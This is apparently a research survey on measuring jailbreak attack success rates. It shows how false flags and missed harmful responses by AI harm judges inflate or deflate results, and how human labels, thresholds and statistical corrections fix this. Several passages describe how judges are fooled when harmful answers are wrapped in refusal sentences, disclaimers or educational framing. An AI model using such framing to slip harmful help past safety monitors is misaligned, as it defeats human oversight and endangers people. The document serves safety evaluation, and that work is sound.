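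Disclaimers cause similar misses. Huang and colleagues found that warnings and educational framing led earlier language-model graders to mark harmful answers as safe. StrongREJECT is vulnerable to this because it gives a response zero if the judge decides that the target model refused, whatever instructions follow the refusal. Huang and colleagues also found that different judge models disagreed more on the refusal question than on either of the other two.

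Maple and colleagues score a response's attitude separately from the help it gives, so a response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it still counts as harmful. For child sexual exploitation, they make no exception for fiction.

### Whether small fragments should count

The strongest argument for a loose definition is that incomplete answers may still help attackers. Hughes and colleagues counted them because "even small harmful snippets can be exploited for future misuse". Someone with 10,000 responses might also assemble a full answer from fragments that a strict grader would not count as successes individually. A grader that looks only for instructions would also miss hateful or defamatory text, which is harmful in itself. Maple and colleagues address this by counting complete, reusable material of that kind as actionable help.

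Loose definitions are also easier to apply consistently. Bin Safi's eight judges counted between 38% and 61% of one target model's responses as something other than a refusal, but between 1.0% and 24.8% as compliance. Most of the spread in compliance rates came from the three smallest judges, and without them the highest rate was about twice the lowest.

An ASR that counts fragments is a poor measure of what an attacker could do with the responses. Chu and colleagues re-examined an attack with a reported success rate above 93% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using JADES, they measured 69%, and most of those successes were partial. A loose standard also sets the threshold for harm where vague and half-useful answers are most common. This raises f, and false flags matter most when N is large.

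The strict definition is therefore the better default for a headline ASR over hundreds or thousands of samples, provided that evaluators have checked the grader on stories, disclaimers and short answers. They can still measure ASR under the loose definition on the same responses. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applied both a yes-or-no safety label and the StrongREJECT rubric to its repeated samples. It kept the two results separate because its check against human labels did not directly validate the rubric.

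## Deciding when a prompt counts as broken

Even a strict grader makes some mistakes, and their effect on the ASR depends on the rule for counting a request as broken, meaning a success for the attacker. The usual rule counts a request as broken if a single response is flagged, which gives an ASR of 70% in the invented evaluation of 100 requests. With the same verdicts, requiring three flags would give 30%, and requiring flags on more than 1% of the responses would give 10%.

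Under the any-flag rule, a few responses can decide the result. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* sampled 25 responses per request from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a basic safety prompt, using 313 requests. Its two graders agreed on 98.85% of the 7,825 responses, but one counted 6 requests as broken and the other counted 16.

Evaluators may pick a rule without noticing, because it can be a setting in their software. Users of Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can combine several graders by taking the most frequent score or by requiring more than half to agree, according to the documentation. Meridian Labs documents a testing tool that works with Inspect and averages repeated runs by default. With yes-or-no verdicts, that average is the share of flagged responses, so evaluators who want ASR@N have to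 choose the maximum instead.

### Requiring several flags

The table shows the effect of requiring more flags before a request counts as broken, at N = 50. The false-success figures are for a judge with f = 1% and independent errors. The last two columns are for a perfect judge, so they show only how much real harm the rule itself discards.

| Flags required | False successes on harmless requests | Requests with p = 2% detected | Requests with p = 10% detected |
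|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 64% | 99% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 26% | 97% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 8% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 57% |

Requiring three flags instead of one nearly eliminates false successes, but it also misses most requests with p = 2%. Such a request produces one harmful response in 50 tries on average, and an attacker needs only one. If the judge with f = 1% also catches all harm, it will flag this request at least three times in 19% of 50-try runs, compared with 8% for a judge that catches all harm and raises no false flags.

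The required number of flags must grow with N. At N = 1,000, the same judge gives a harmless request ten false flags on average, so nearly every harmless request would get at least three. Requiring 18 brings the false success rate back to about 1.4%. With a perfect judge, a request with p = 2% now counts as broken about 70% of the time, because a larger sample makes it easier to tell 2% from 1%. But a request with p = 0.1% will almost never reach 18 flags, even though it has a 63% chance of producing real harm in 1,000 tries.

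A minimum share of flags, γ, adjusts to N automatically. As N grows, the request counts as broken if

s × p + f × (1 − p) > γ.

This rule tests whether harm is more common than a certain level. If harm is rarer than that, further sampling will not reveal it.

Requiring more flags helps much less when false flags are concentrated on a few requests. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses to one request in ten and none to the others. The average f is still 1%, but requiring three flags instead of one at N = 50 lowers the false success rate only from 9.9% to 8.9%.

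### Choosing the number from human labels

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) used human labels to decide how many flags to require in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They judged 25 responses per request, with the prompt unchanged in one condition and with small random changes in six others. Three authors labelled 1,220 groups of 25 responses, one person per group, and recorded whether at least one response complied with the request. For each condition, the researchers then set the required share of flagged responses to minimise the average of two error rates, the share of harmless groups counted as broken and the share of groups with real compliance that the rule missed.

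In one condition, the best rule was to require more than two flags out of 25. False positives fell from 19.7% of harmless groups to 4.9%, but misses rose from zero to 10.2%, so the average of the two error rates fell only from 9.8% to 7.6%. In three other conditions, requiring two or three flags lowered the average error by 0.5 to 2.8 points. The any-flag rule was still best in the remaining three conditions and in the pooled data, where it had 11.2% false positives and 3.8% misses. The real gains are probably smaller, because Vega and colleagues measured the errors on the same labels they used to choose the rules.

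These figures also suggest that a harm judge's false flags cluster in certain groups. If every harmless group had the same f and the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 19.7% under the any-flag rule would imply an f of about 0.9%. Only about 0.1% of harmless groups would then get three flags, but 4.9% did. Labelling mistakes could explain part of the difference, since a labeller who overlooked real compliance would make several correct flags look false.

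The best rule also depends on what share of requests is truly broken, and weighting the two error rates equally ignores this. With the rates from that condition, requiring three flags misclassifies fewer requests if less than about 59% of them are truly broken. The choice of rule matters a great deal for a well-defended model. With a safety instruction, Llama 2 7B complied with 4.2% of unchanged requests, and Vega and colleagues measured an increase of 11.6 points under the any-flag rule and 5.1 points when three flags were required.

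### Judging the same response again

Evaluators can reduce the random noise in a judge's verdicts by judging each response several times.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge labeled it harmful in all ten verdicts. Compared with a single verdict, this lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points across 11 combinations of attack, target model and judge, but did not change the ranking of the attack methods. When they set the judge's temperature (how random its output is) to 0, requiring ten verdicts made no difference, so the drop came entirely from the judge's randomness.

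The size of the effect is uncertain. The results section describes a test set of 10 requests, where one changed result changes the ASR by 10 percentage points, but an appendix calculates margins of error as if there were 1,000 requests. With five runs on each of 10 requests, an ASR of 86% would have a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 93%, or wider if runs on the same request tend to have the same outcome.

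The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of judge temperature. According to the introduction, raising it from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points, but according to the results, it lowers the ASR by 15 to 54 points, with the largest drop, from 86% to 32%, occurring when ten verdicts are required. The second account fits the ten-verdict rule, because a judge that flags a response 90% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

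The same arithmetic is a reason not to treat the lower ASR as correct. If that response is truly harmful, requiring ten harmful verdicts discards it about two times in three, whereas a majority of five verdicts would keep it 99% of the time. If the judge flags a response 10% of the time, a majority of five would flag it only 0.9% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority of three runs agreed with human labels better than a single run did on average. It also found that turning off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable but less accurate.

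Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make verdicts repeatable, especially when the judge runs on a cloud service. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform and found rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. Those judges compared the quality of answers, so the rates for harm verdicts may differ. *The Safety Operator* (2026) takes the majority of five safety verdicts even at temperature 0, partly to guard against malformed output and service failures.

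Repeating a judgment removes random noise but leaves stable mistakes in place. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, a single run of Qwen 3 8B matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time, yet the verdict changed on 36.7% of items when the two answers switched places. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not have exposed this bias. Similarly, a harm judge that mistakes a warning about phishing for a phishing guide will probably do so on all ten readings.

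Evaluators can remove random false flags by re-judging only the flagged responses. In the invented evaluation, judging each flagged response four more times would take 6,000 calls, while doing the same for all responses would take 400,000. Re-judging only flagged responses doesn't recover harmful ones that the judge missed at random, but those misses matter less when N is large.

### Agreement among several judges

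Using different judges could correct one judge's stable mistakes if the others didn't share them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave reason to doubt this, and Iyengar showed in October 2026 that adding judges can even make wrong acceptances more likely. Iyengar's data were answers to mathematics and science questions, and each verdict came from one of eight language-model judges chosen at random.

With enough votes, a majority accepts a wrong answer if more than half of the judges would accept it, and rejects it if fewer would. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, going from one vote to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Voting lowers precision on a task if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Here the pooled factors were 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for correct ones.

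The eight extra votes made little practical difference, changing the share of problems for which the system submitted a correct answer by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter and, with 64 samples per question, raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 points. Whether voting helps therefore depends on whether most of the judges miss a typical mistake or only a few do.

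The same can happen with harm judges. Suppose 1% of harmless responses contain a misleading passage, and each judge wrongly flags those responses 75% of the time and the rest 0.1% of the time. If the votes on a given response are independent, f is 0.85% for one judge, 0.90% for a majority of five, and 0.24% when all five must agree. But if each judge independently catches 90% of harmful responses, all five will flag only 59% of them.

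Choosing judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on a general benchmark of paired answers, where each was right 91% to 93% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the average single judge was right 71% of the time. Combining strong judges with weaker open-weight ones made errors more independent and produced the most accurate majority vote on the safety pairs, but that vote was right only 71.3% of the time.

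Even a unanimous verdict is less reliable when judges make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges how one sentence related to another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time.

Agreement is still useful for deciding which responses people should check. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a study of risky behaviour by AI agents, a panel of five judges was right on 97.7% of the samples where it was unanimous. Where only a majority agreed, individual judges were right 44% to 61% of the time. Such splits can be common, as in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), where three judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of about 276,000 items. For some small target models, using only one of the judges could reverse the finding on whether a safeguard had helped.

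### Confirming the flagged responses

Evaluators can also keep the any-flag rule but count a flag only if a second grader or a person confirms it. In the example with N = 50 and f = 1%, suppose the second grader confirms 10% of the false flags and 90% of the true ones. The false success rate falls from 39.5% to 4.9%. If the first judge flags every harmful response, the chance of detecting a request with p = 2% falls only from 64% to 60%. Requiring three flags would reduce it to 8%.

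This works only if the second grader can recognise the first one's mistakes. If it confirmed half of the false flags, the false success rate would still be 22%. Its f on ordinary harmless responses does not show how well it will do, because the harmless responses it rechecks are ones the first grader already got wrong.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) sent every response flagged by a first scorer to five judges from different companies and counted it as a success only if at least four confirmed it. Between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged responses met this threshold, depending on the target model and attack method. The table shows how attack success rates against three Anthropic models change with the number of judges required. The rates for each model come from 15,652 attempts, one per request for each of two attack methods.

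| Target model | One judge | Two judges | Three judges | Four judges | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 looks safest under every rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap places when the rule requires three judges instead of two. The low rates in the last column are largely due to one judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the flagged responses, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%, so when all five must agree, Gemini's verdict largely decides the result. An earlier panel of three had the opposite problem, because one judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the flags. Evaluators should check how often each judge confirms a flag before deciding how many must agree.

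Franco points out that a second grader cannot catch harm that the first one missed. So the first grader should be sensitive, even if it raises many false flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies this principle in a safeguard for a deployed model, where a classifier that uses little compute passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. In an evaluation with a million responses, passing on 10% would leave the second grader with 100,000, which is feasible for a model but not for people.

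People who confirm successes need written criteria and the full response. About a fifth of the successes that Franco's panel confirmed opened with a refusal or an educational framing, and in a small manual sample most such responses went on to give the requested help. *AnchorRep* (2026) checked every flagged success against its new defence by hand, overturned a flag only if it met a listed criterion, and applied the same procedure to rival defences. Empty answers that merely sounded dangerous were common among the flags for its own defence but absent from the others. Such a difference is more convincing if the reviewers don't know which defence produced each response.

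If a run stops at its first success, that success should be confirmed before the run ends. Otherwise a false flag can end the run early, as it did for Hughes and colleagues. Monteuuis and colleagues tested an automated version of this check, requiring ten harmful verdicts before the search for a successful attack could stop. The share of attacks that then passed ten further verdicts was 12 to 30 percentage points higher than when the search stopped after one verdict.

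### Rare harm and repeatable failure

If a single harmful response could be disastrous, evaluators should count a request as broken after one confirmed flag. *BARC-Bench* (2026) uses this standard for AI agents carrying out ordinary tasks. An agent passes a task only if all five attempts are free of safety violations, because even one violation can do serious damage. Requiring at least three flags would be a mistake here, because one harmful response is enough to cause the damage. The extra flags would only be evidence that the first was right, and checking the first response directly gives better evidence.

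Requiring a minimum share of responses to be flagged is suited to testing whether the target model fails often enough that an ordinary user would get harmful help, or that an attacker could rely on the same method again. Requiring every response to be harmful is usually too strict. A request with p = 90% would fail that test about two times in three with ten responses, and Monteuuis and colleagues show that as the number of responses grows, only requests that always succeed pass. A cut-off such as half the responses is easier to interpret. It is also much less sensitive to judge error than the any-flag rule, because a few false flags rarely move a request across it.

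Some evaluations need to answer both questions. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) sampled three responses per request and reported two rates. For one agent system, 50.0% of responses were harmful, and 72% of requests drew at least one harmful response. If every request had a 50% chance of drawing a harmful response each time, the second figure would have been about 87.5%. The lower figure suggests the system failed repeatedly on some requests and rarely or never on others, which neither rate would have shown alone.

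## Finding the harmful responses a judge misses

Checking flagged responses more carefully removes false successes, but it cannot find harmful responses that the judge never flagged. To estimate the miss rate in the invented evaluation of 100 requests, evaluators need human labels for some of the 98,500 unflagged responses.

### Why labels on flagged responses are not enough

Suppose people read all 1,500 flagged responses and confirm 600 as harmful. The judge's sensitivity would be 100% if the 98,500 unflagged responses were all harmless, but 0.6% if they were all harmful. The judge's verdicts and the human labels would be identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) use this argument in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* to prove that labels on selected items alone can't give a useful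 upper limit on what a filter has missed. They write mainly about filters that select documents for people to review, but the proof applies equally to a harm judge.

Adding a few labels from the unflagged group helps only if evaluators weight them correctly. Otherwise the estimate has what medical researchers call verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so that group probably has about 50 cancers in total. Scaling up the abnormal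 group in the same way gives about 67 cancers, which lowers the estimated sensitivity to 57%.

Evaluators also have to check flagged and unflagged responses to the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes the test being studied look more accurate than it is. Evaluators risk the same error if people check the flagged responses and a second model checks the rest.

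### When the judge flags nothing

The clearest example of a judge that misses failures comes from outside jailbreak testing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed or failed each test conversation, and people then reviewed the transcripts. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring failure patterns. The check had caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In another batch, the check passed all 100 conversations, but the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

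Multiplying a flag rate of zero by a correction factor still gives zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent human labels, such a result puts no limit on the true rate. A sensitivity measured elsewhere would help only if it also held for the harm in the new run. If the judge caught half of the harm on a request, no flags in 1,000 independent responses would put p below about 0.6%. But a judge that never detects that kind of harm would flag nothing however large p is.

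Most of the ordering agent's undetected defects passed because the pass-or-fail check ignored the judge model's notes and scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and none of those 125 failed. The judge's instructions offered scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about shopping carts or order confirmation under brand voice.

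The one-in-five figure therefore reflects a badly connected system more than a language model's ability to recognise defects. It also comes from a single agent and a few patterns, so it can't be used to estimate a harm judge's miss rate. But it suggests a simple check for any judge that explains its verdicts, which is to search its explanations for unflagged responses for descriptions of harm.

### What harm judges tend to miss

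Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether the text around a harmful answer changes a judge's verdict. They added a fixed passage before or after each of 300 harmful responses, without changing the response itself. The table gives the share of responses that a judge had correctly labelled harmful but labelled safe once the passage was added.

| Judge | After adding a refusal sentence | After adding an educational framing |
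|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions to grade only content | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The general instructions already included a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe, but shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing worked much better with the same model.

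Judging the response again recovers few of these misses. With the educational framing, Llama Guard 4 labelled 11.9% of the responses safe on all three readings, almost as many as on a single reading. The misses also depended on the topic and on which model wrote the response. With the refusal sentence, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 46% of disinformation responses but on none of the 17 about malware. It changed its verdict on 39% of responses written by Vicuna, compared with 8% of those written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This judge could therefore make one target model look safer than another because of how it writes.

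Because Zhou and colleagues added the passages themselves, their rates don't show how often a judge misses harm in an ordinary run. But real responses can take this form, as Franco's confirmed successes showed. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) also found that one prompted judge scored responses too low when they refused first and then complied.

A judge may also overlook harm in a task that looks innocent. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes a response that faithfully translated a claim that discussing the dangers of smoking only causes panic. The reference label was unsafe because the response added no warning or correction. One safety judge agreed with that label, but another called the response safe. Reviewing responses on which judges disagree is a good way to find harmful ones that a judge missed.

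### The AI Security Leaderboard audit

Partial and highly technical answers are harder to grade. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of such answers for a public ranking by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Its judge uses GPT-5.4-mini to score how far a response complies, how relevant it is and how many items it contains from a list of harmful details. The judge flags a response only if all three scores reach their thresholds.

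Five members of the organisation's testing team labelled 600 responses and initially found 10 false positives and 74 misses. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 responses without seeing the judge's verdict or the first label, and confirmed 8 of the false positives and 58 of the misses. The table gives the final rates with 95% intervals.

| Domain | False-positive rate (f) | Miss rate (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
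| Biological | 0 of 20: 0% (0–16.1%) | 20 of 60: 33.3% (22.7–45.9%) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66: 7.6% (3.3–16.5%) | 8 of 42: 19.0% (10.0–33.3%) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92: 0% (0–4.0%) | 5 of 44: 11.4% (5.0–24.0%) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85: 1.2% (0.2–6.4%) | 14 of 52: 26.9% (16.8–40.3%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91: 2.2% (0.6–7.7%) | 11 of 48: 22.9% (13.3–36.5%) |
| **All** | **8 of 354: 2.3% (1.1–4.4%)** | **58 of 246: 23.6% (18.7–29.3%)** |

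Timm and colleagues do not break the misses down by cause. The list of details is a plausible cause, because it came from a single model's answers and, like GuidedEval's lists, may leave out other routes to the same goal. The human labels are also limited, because the labellers were not experts in the five domains and judged whether a technical answer was specific enough for an expert to check, not whether it was correct. Some of the 58 misses may therefore be confident but wrong answers, and the labellers may have overlooked useful details they didn't recognise.

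The team relabelled only the responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, so its corrections could only bring the results closer to the judge's. It left the labels unchanged on the other 516 of the 600 responses, where both may have labelled some harmful responses harmless. Correcting those mistakes would have raised the measured rates. A second person labelled a fifth of the 600 responses, but the team used those labels only to measure how well labellers agreed.

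The way the team drew the sample probably matters more. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it aimed for equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses and got 194 and 206. Of the unflagged responses, 58 were harmful, or 28%. Timm and colleagues did not reweight these labels to match the share of responses the judge flagged in the full run. Suppose, hypothetically, that this share was 10% and that the sample represents each group well. Every 1,000 responses would then include about 97 harmful ones that the judge caught and 253 that it missed, for a miss rate of 72%. The false-positive rate would be only about 0.5%. The reported miss rate of 23.6% is correct for the full run only if the judge flagged close to half of the responses there too.

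The team labelled 100 random responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None was harmful after relabelling, so the audit cannot give a miss rate for either model. Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors do not affect the comparison between models, but they have miss rates to compare only for Gemini (25%) and Grok (23%).

### No harm found in 300 responses

In the evaluation of 100 requests, suppose people label a random 300 of the 98,500 unflagged responses and find none harmful. The 95% upper limit on the harmful share of unflagged responses is then about 3/300, or 1%. That allows about 985 missed harmful responses, more than the estimated 600 harmful ones among the flagged responses, so the judge's sensitivity could be from 38% to 100%.

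One or two discoveries change the estimate drastically. The table takes the 600 as exact.

| Harmful responses found among 300 | Estimated misses in the run | 95% upper limit on misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 985 | 100% |
| 1 | 328 | about 1,550 | 65% |
| 2 | 657 | about 2,050 | 48% |

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability. In their example, 40 patients with normal scans had biopsies, and the estimated sensitivity rises from 77% to 87% if those biopsies find one missed cancer instead of two. They conclude that standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds very few misses.

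A larger random sample lowers the limit only slowly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that 598 labels without a harmful response would lower it to 0.5%, which still allows about 490 missed responses. Showing that there are fewer than 60, and so that sensitivity is above about 91%, would require reading around 4,800 unflagged responses without finding any harm. Even a procedure that uses the earlier labels to choose each response needs at least about 1,500 labels on average to give the same guarantee and succeed 95% of the time when there are no misses. The minimum is that high because the guarantee must hold wherever the misses are.

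### Sampling where misses are likely

Evaluators who want a good estimate, rather than a guarantee, can concentrate the labels on suspicious responses. They divide the unflagged responses into groups and label a random sample from each, taking a larger share from groups where misses seem likely. Middling scores, long answers and disagreement between judges are all useful signs. The estimated number of misses is then

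missed responses = sum over groups of (group size × harmful share of the group's sample).

Here is an invented result for the same evaluation, again with 300 labels.

| Unflagged responses | Group size | Labelled | Harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling score, or judges disagree | 2,500 | 150 | 15 | 250 |
| Other long answers | 6,000 | 100 | 2 | 120 |
| Short answers with low scores | 90,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
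| **Total** | **98,500** | **300** | **17** | **370** |

The estimated sensitivity is 600 out of 970, or 62%. Without the weights, 17 harmful responses in 300 would give an estimate of nearly 5,600 misses. A random sample of 300 would probably have contained only about one miss.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for estimating how many rule-breaking comments a platform fails to remove. A poor classifier makes the groups less useful but does not bias the estimate, because people still assign the labels. Evaluators can also define the groups by experimental condition. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), eight people labeled 2,869 responses covering every combination of target model, attack type and harm category.

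This allocation works poorly for the large group of short answers. Even if none of the 50 labeled answers is harmful, the group's harmful share could be as high as 5.8%, or about 5,200 misses. That upper limit is much higher than the one from 300 random labels. Evaluators should therefore keep a substantial part of their labels for responses that look safe.

The method saves more labels when the scores help identify errors. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) sorted items into groups and gave items the model was likely to get wrong a higher chance of selection. With 100 labels on an image-recognition task, this was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. With 500 labels on a credit-default dataset, it was only 1.4 times as efficient. Selecting by score without groups was slightly worse than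 random sampling on one medical dataset. A judge that confidently calls a harmful story safe will give it a low score, so evaluators won't find that error by using the judge's own scores, but they might find it by using a different judge's.

People also miss problems, which is another reason to use two labellers. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one labeller had missed.

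### When more sampling makes up for misses

As derived earlier, the effect of random misses on ASR shrinks as N grows, but the effect of a blind spot covering every harmful response to a request does not. If misses were random at the leaderboard's average sensitivity of 76%, it would take about 1.3 times as many responses to reach the same ASR as with a judge that misses nothing.

A miss caused by a response's style does not always lower the ASR. If the target model sometimes gives the same answer without an opening refusal, further samples will eventually include a version that the judge flags. They won't if the model always opens with a refusal, or if the judge's instructions leave out that kind of harm. Evaluators can find out which is more common by checking which requests their labelled misses come from. A miss does not change the ASR if the same request also has a confirmed flag, but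 it makes the ASR too low if the request has no flags.

The thirty requests without flags therefore deserve extra labels, but even spending a large share of the budget on them leaves much uncertain. If people read ten responses to each request and find no harm, there could still be about 300 harmful responses among the 30,000, enough for all thirty requests to be broken. If only one of a request's 1,000 responses is harmful, people would have to read 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. It is more practical to run a second, more sensitive judge on all 30,000 responses and have people read the ones it flags, though this will still miss any harmful responses that neither judge flags.

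More data does not help when an evaluation measures the share of single responses that succeed. The leaderboard calls an attack method universal in a domain if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests. At 76% sensitivity, a method that truly succeeded on 90% would score about 69% and miss the threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the harmful responses, even a method that always worked would score about 67%, unless its answers were easier to recognise than average. The judge's misses may be part of the reason the leaderboard's random search found no universal method in biology against any of the four models in its final ranking. They don't make passing the threshold impossible, because methods chosen by an expert passed it in biology against Grok 4.3.

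## Correcting an attack success rate for judge error

Once people have labelled some of the responses, evaluators can use the labels to correct the reported ASR. In the invented evaluation of 100 requests, the judge gave an ASR@1,000 of 70%, and people upheld 40% of the flags they read. The corrected ASR could then be 28%, 44%, or anything else from 5% to 70%, depending on how the false flags are distributed across the requests.

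### Two corrections based on precision

The simplest correction multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does. Here that gives 70% × 0.4 = 28%. Beyer and colleagues instead give a request credit for every flag it has. If each flag is right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K flags is right is

1 − (1 − precision)^K.

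| Flags per request (K) | Requests | Expected true successes, multiplying by precision | Expected true successes, crediting every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 16 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 18.4 |
| 136 | 10 | 4 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **28** | **44.4** |

Multiplication is appropriate when the flags on a request are either all correct or all wrong, and crediting every flag is appropriate when errors are independent. If precision varies between requests, following a beta distribution, so that the correctness of two flags on the same request has a correlation of 0.5, the total is about 38, which is between the results of the two methods.

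The true attack success rate can fall below 28% or above 44%, because both calculations apply the pooled precision of 40% to every request. That precision mostly reflects the ten heavily flagged requests, which account for 1,360 of the 1,500 flags. If the 140 flags on the other sixty requests are all false, a pooled precision of 40% implies a precision of 44% on the ten, and at most 10% of the requests are true successes. If the 140 flags are all correct, the same pooled precision implies a precision of 34% on the ten, and at least 64% of the requests are true successes.

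### What the flag counts allow without assumptions

Evaluators can set limits on the confirmed ASR without assuming where the 600 correct flags fall. The correct flags must be spread over at least five requests, because each heavily flagged request can hold at most 136. All seventy flagged requests could have at least one correct flag. The confirmed ASR is therefore between 5% and 70%. Sampling error in the 40% shifts the lower limit by only one request in either direction.

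People can narrow this range with little reading by checking the flags that decide the most successes. Checking each of the forty single flags settles one request. If they check all forty, which takes about forty minutes, and uphold ten, the range shrinks from 65 points wide to 25, running from 15% to 40%. The new width would be 25 points however many they upheld, because only the thirty requests with several flags would still be open.

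They can then move to the twenty requests with five flags each, reading each request's flags until they find a correct one or run out. Suppose twelve of the twenty have one. This takes roughly 65 labels, five on each of the eight requests without a correct flag and perhaps two on each of the others. On the ten heavily flagged requests, suppose they find a correct flag within the first few readings for eight and none in sixteen for the other two. The confirmed ASR is now 10 + 12 + 8 = 30%, and it could reach 32% if the last two requests each have a correct flag among those nobody has read.

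That result took about 150 labels, half as many as the earlier audit of randomly chosen flags, and did not require the pooled precision. Multiplying by that precision gave a close figure, 28%, but only because of the outcome invented for this example. If people had upheld 35 of the single flags, the confirmed ASR would have been at least 55%.

This procedure also follows Nguyen and colleagues' advice to check a judge on whole requests, where its verdicts determine success, even after checking it on individual responses. The 30% is still a lower limit on the true ASR, because the judge may have missed a harmful response to any of the remaining requests.

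### Correcting the share of harmful responses

Evaluators who have error rates for the judge, but no labels from the run itself, can use a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. It corrects the share of *responses* that are harmful (b), starting from the earlier relation for the share the judge flags:

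flag rate = s × b + f × (1 − b) = f + (s − f) × b.

Solving for b gives

b = (flag rate − f) / (s − f).

Medical writers use specificity, the share of harmless cases that a test correctly passes, which is 1 − f. In their notation the same estimator is

b = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the flag rate expected if every response were harmless. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for harmful responses the judge misses. The table shows the corrected rate for a flag rate of 1.5% and a sensitivity of 85%.

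| Assumed false-positive rate (f) | Corrected share of harmful responses |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.18% |
| 1.0% | 0.60% |
| 1.4% | 0.12% |
| 1.5% | 0% |
| 1.6% | −0.12%, which evaluators would report as 0 |

Raising f from 1.0% to 1.4% reduces the estimated harm by four-fifths. The sensitivity matters far less. Lowering it from 85% to 75% while keeping f at 1% raises the estimate only from 0.60% to 0.68%.

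The raw flag rate overstates harm when b is below f / (f + 1 − s) and understates it when b is above that value. For s = 85% and f = 1%, the crossover is at 6.25%, so raw flag rates for well-defended target models will usually be too high.

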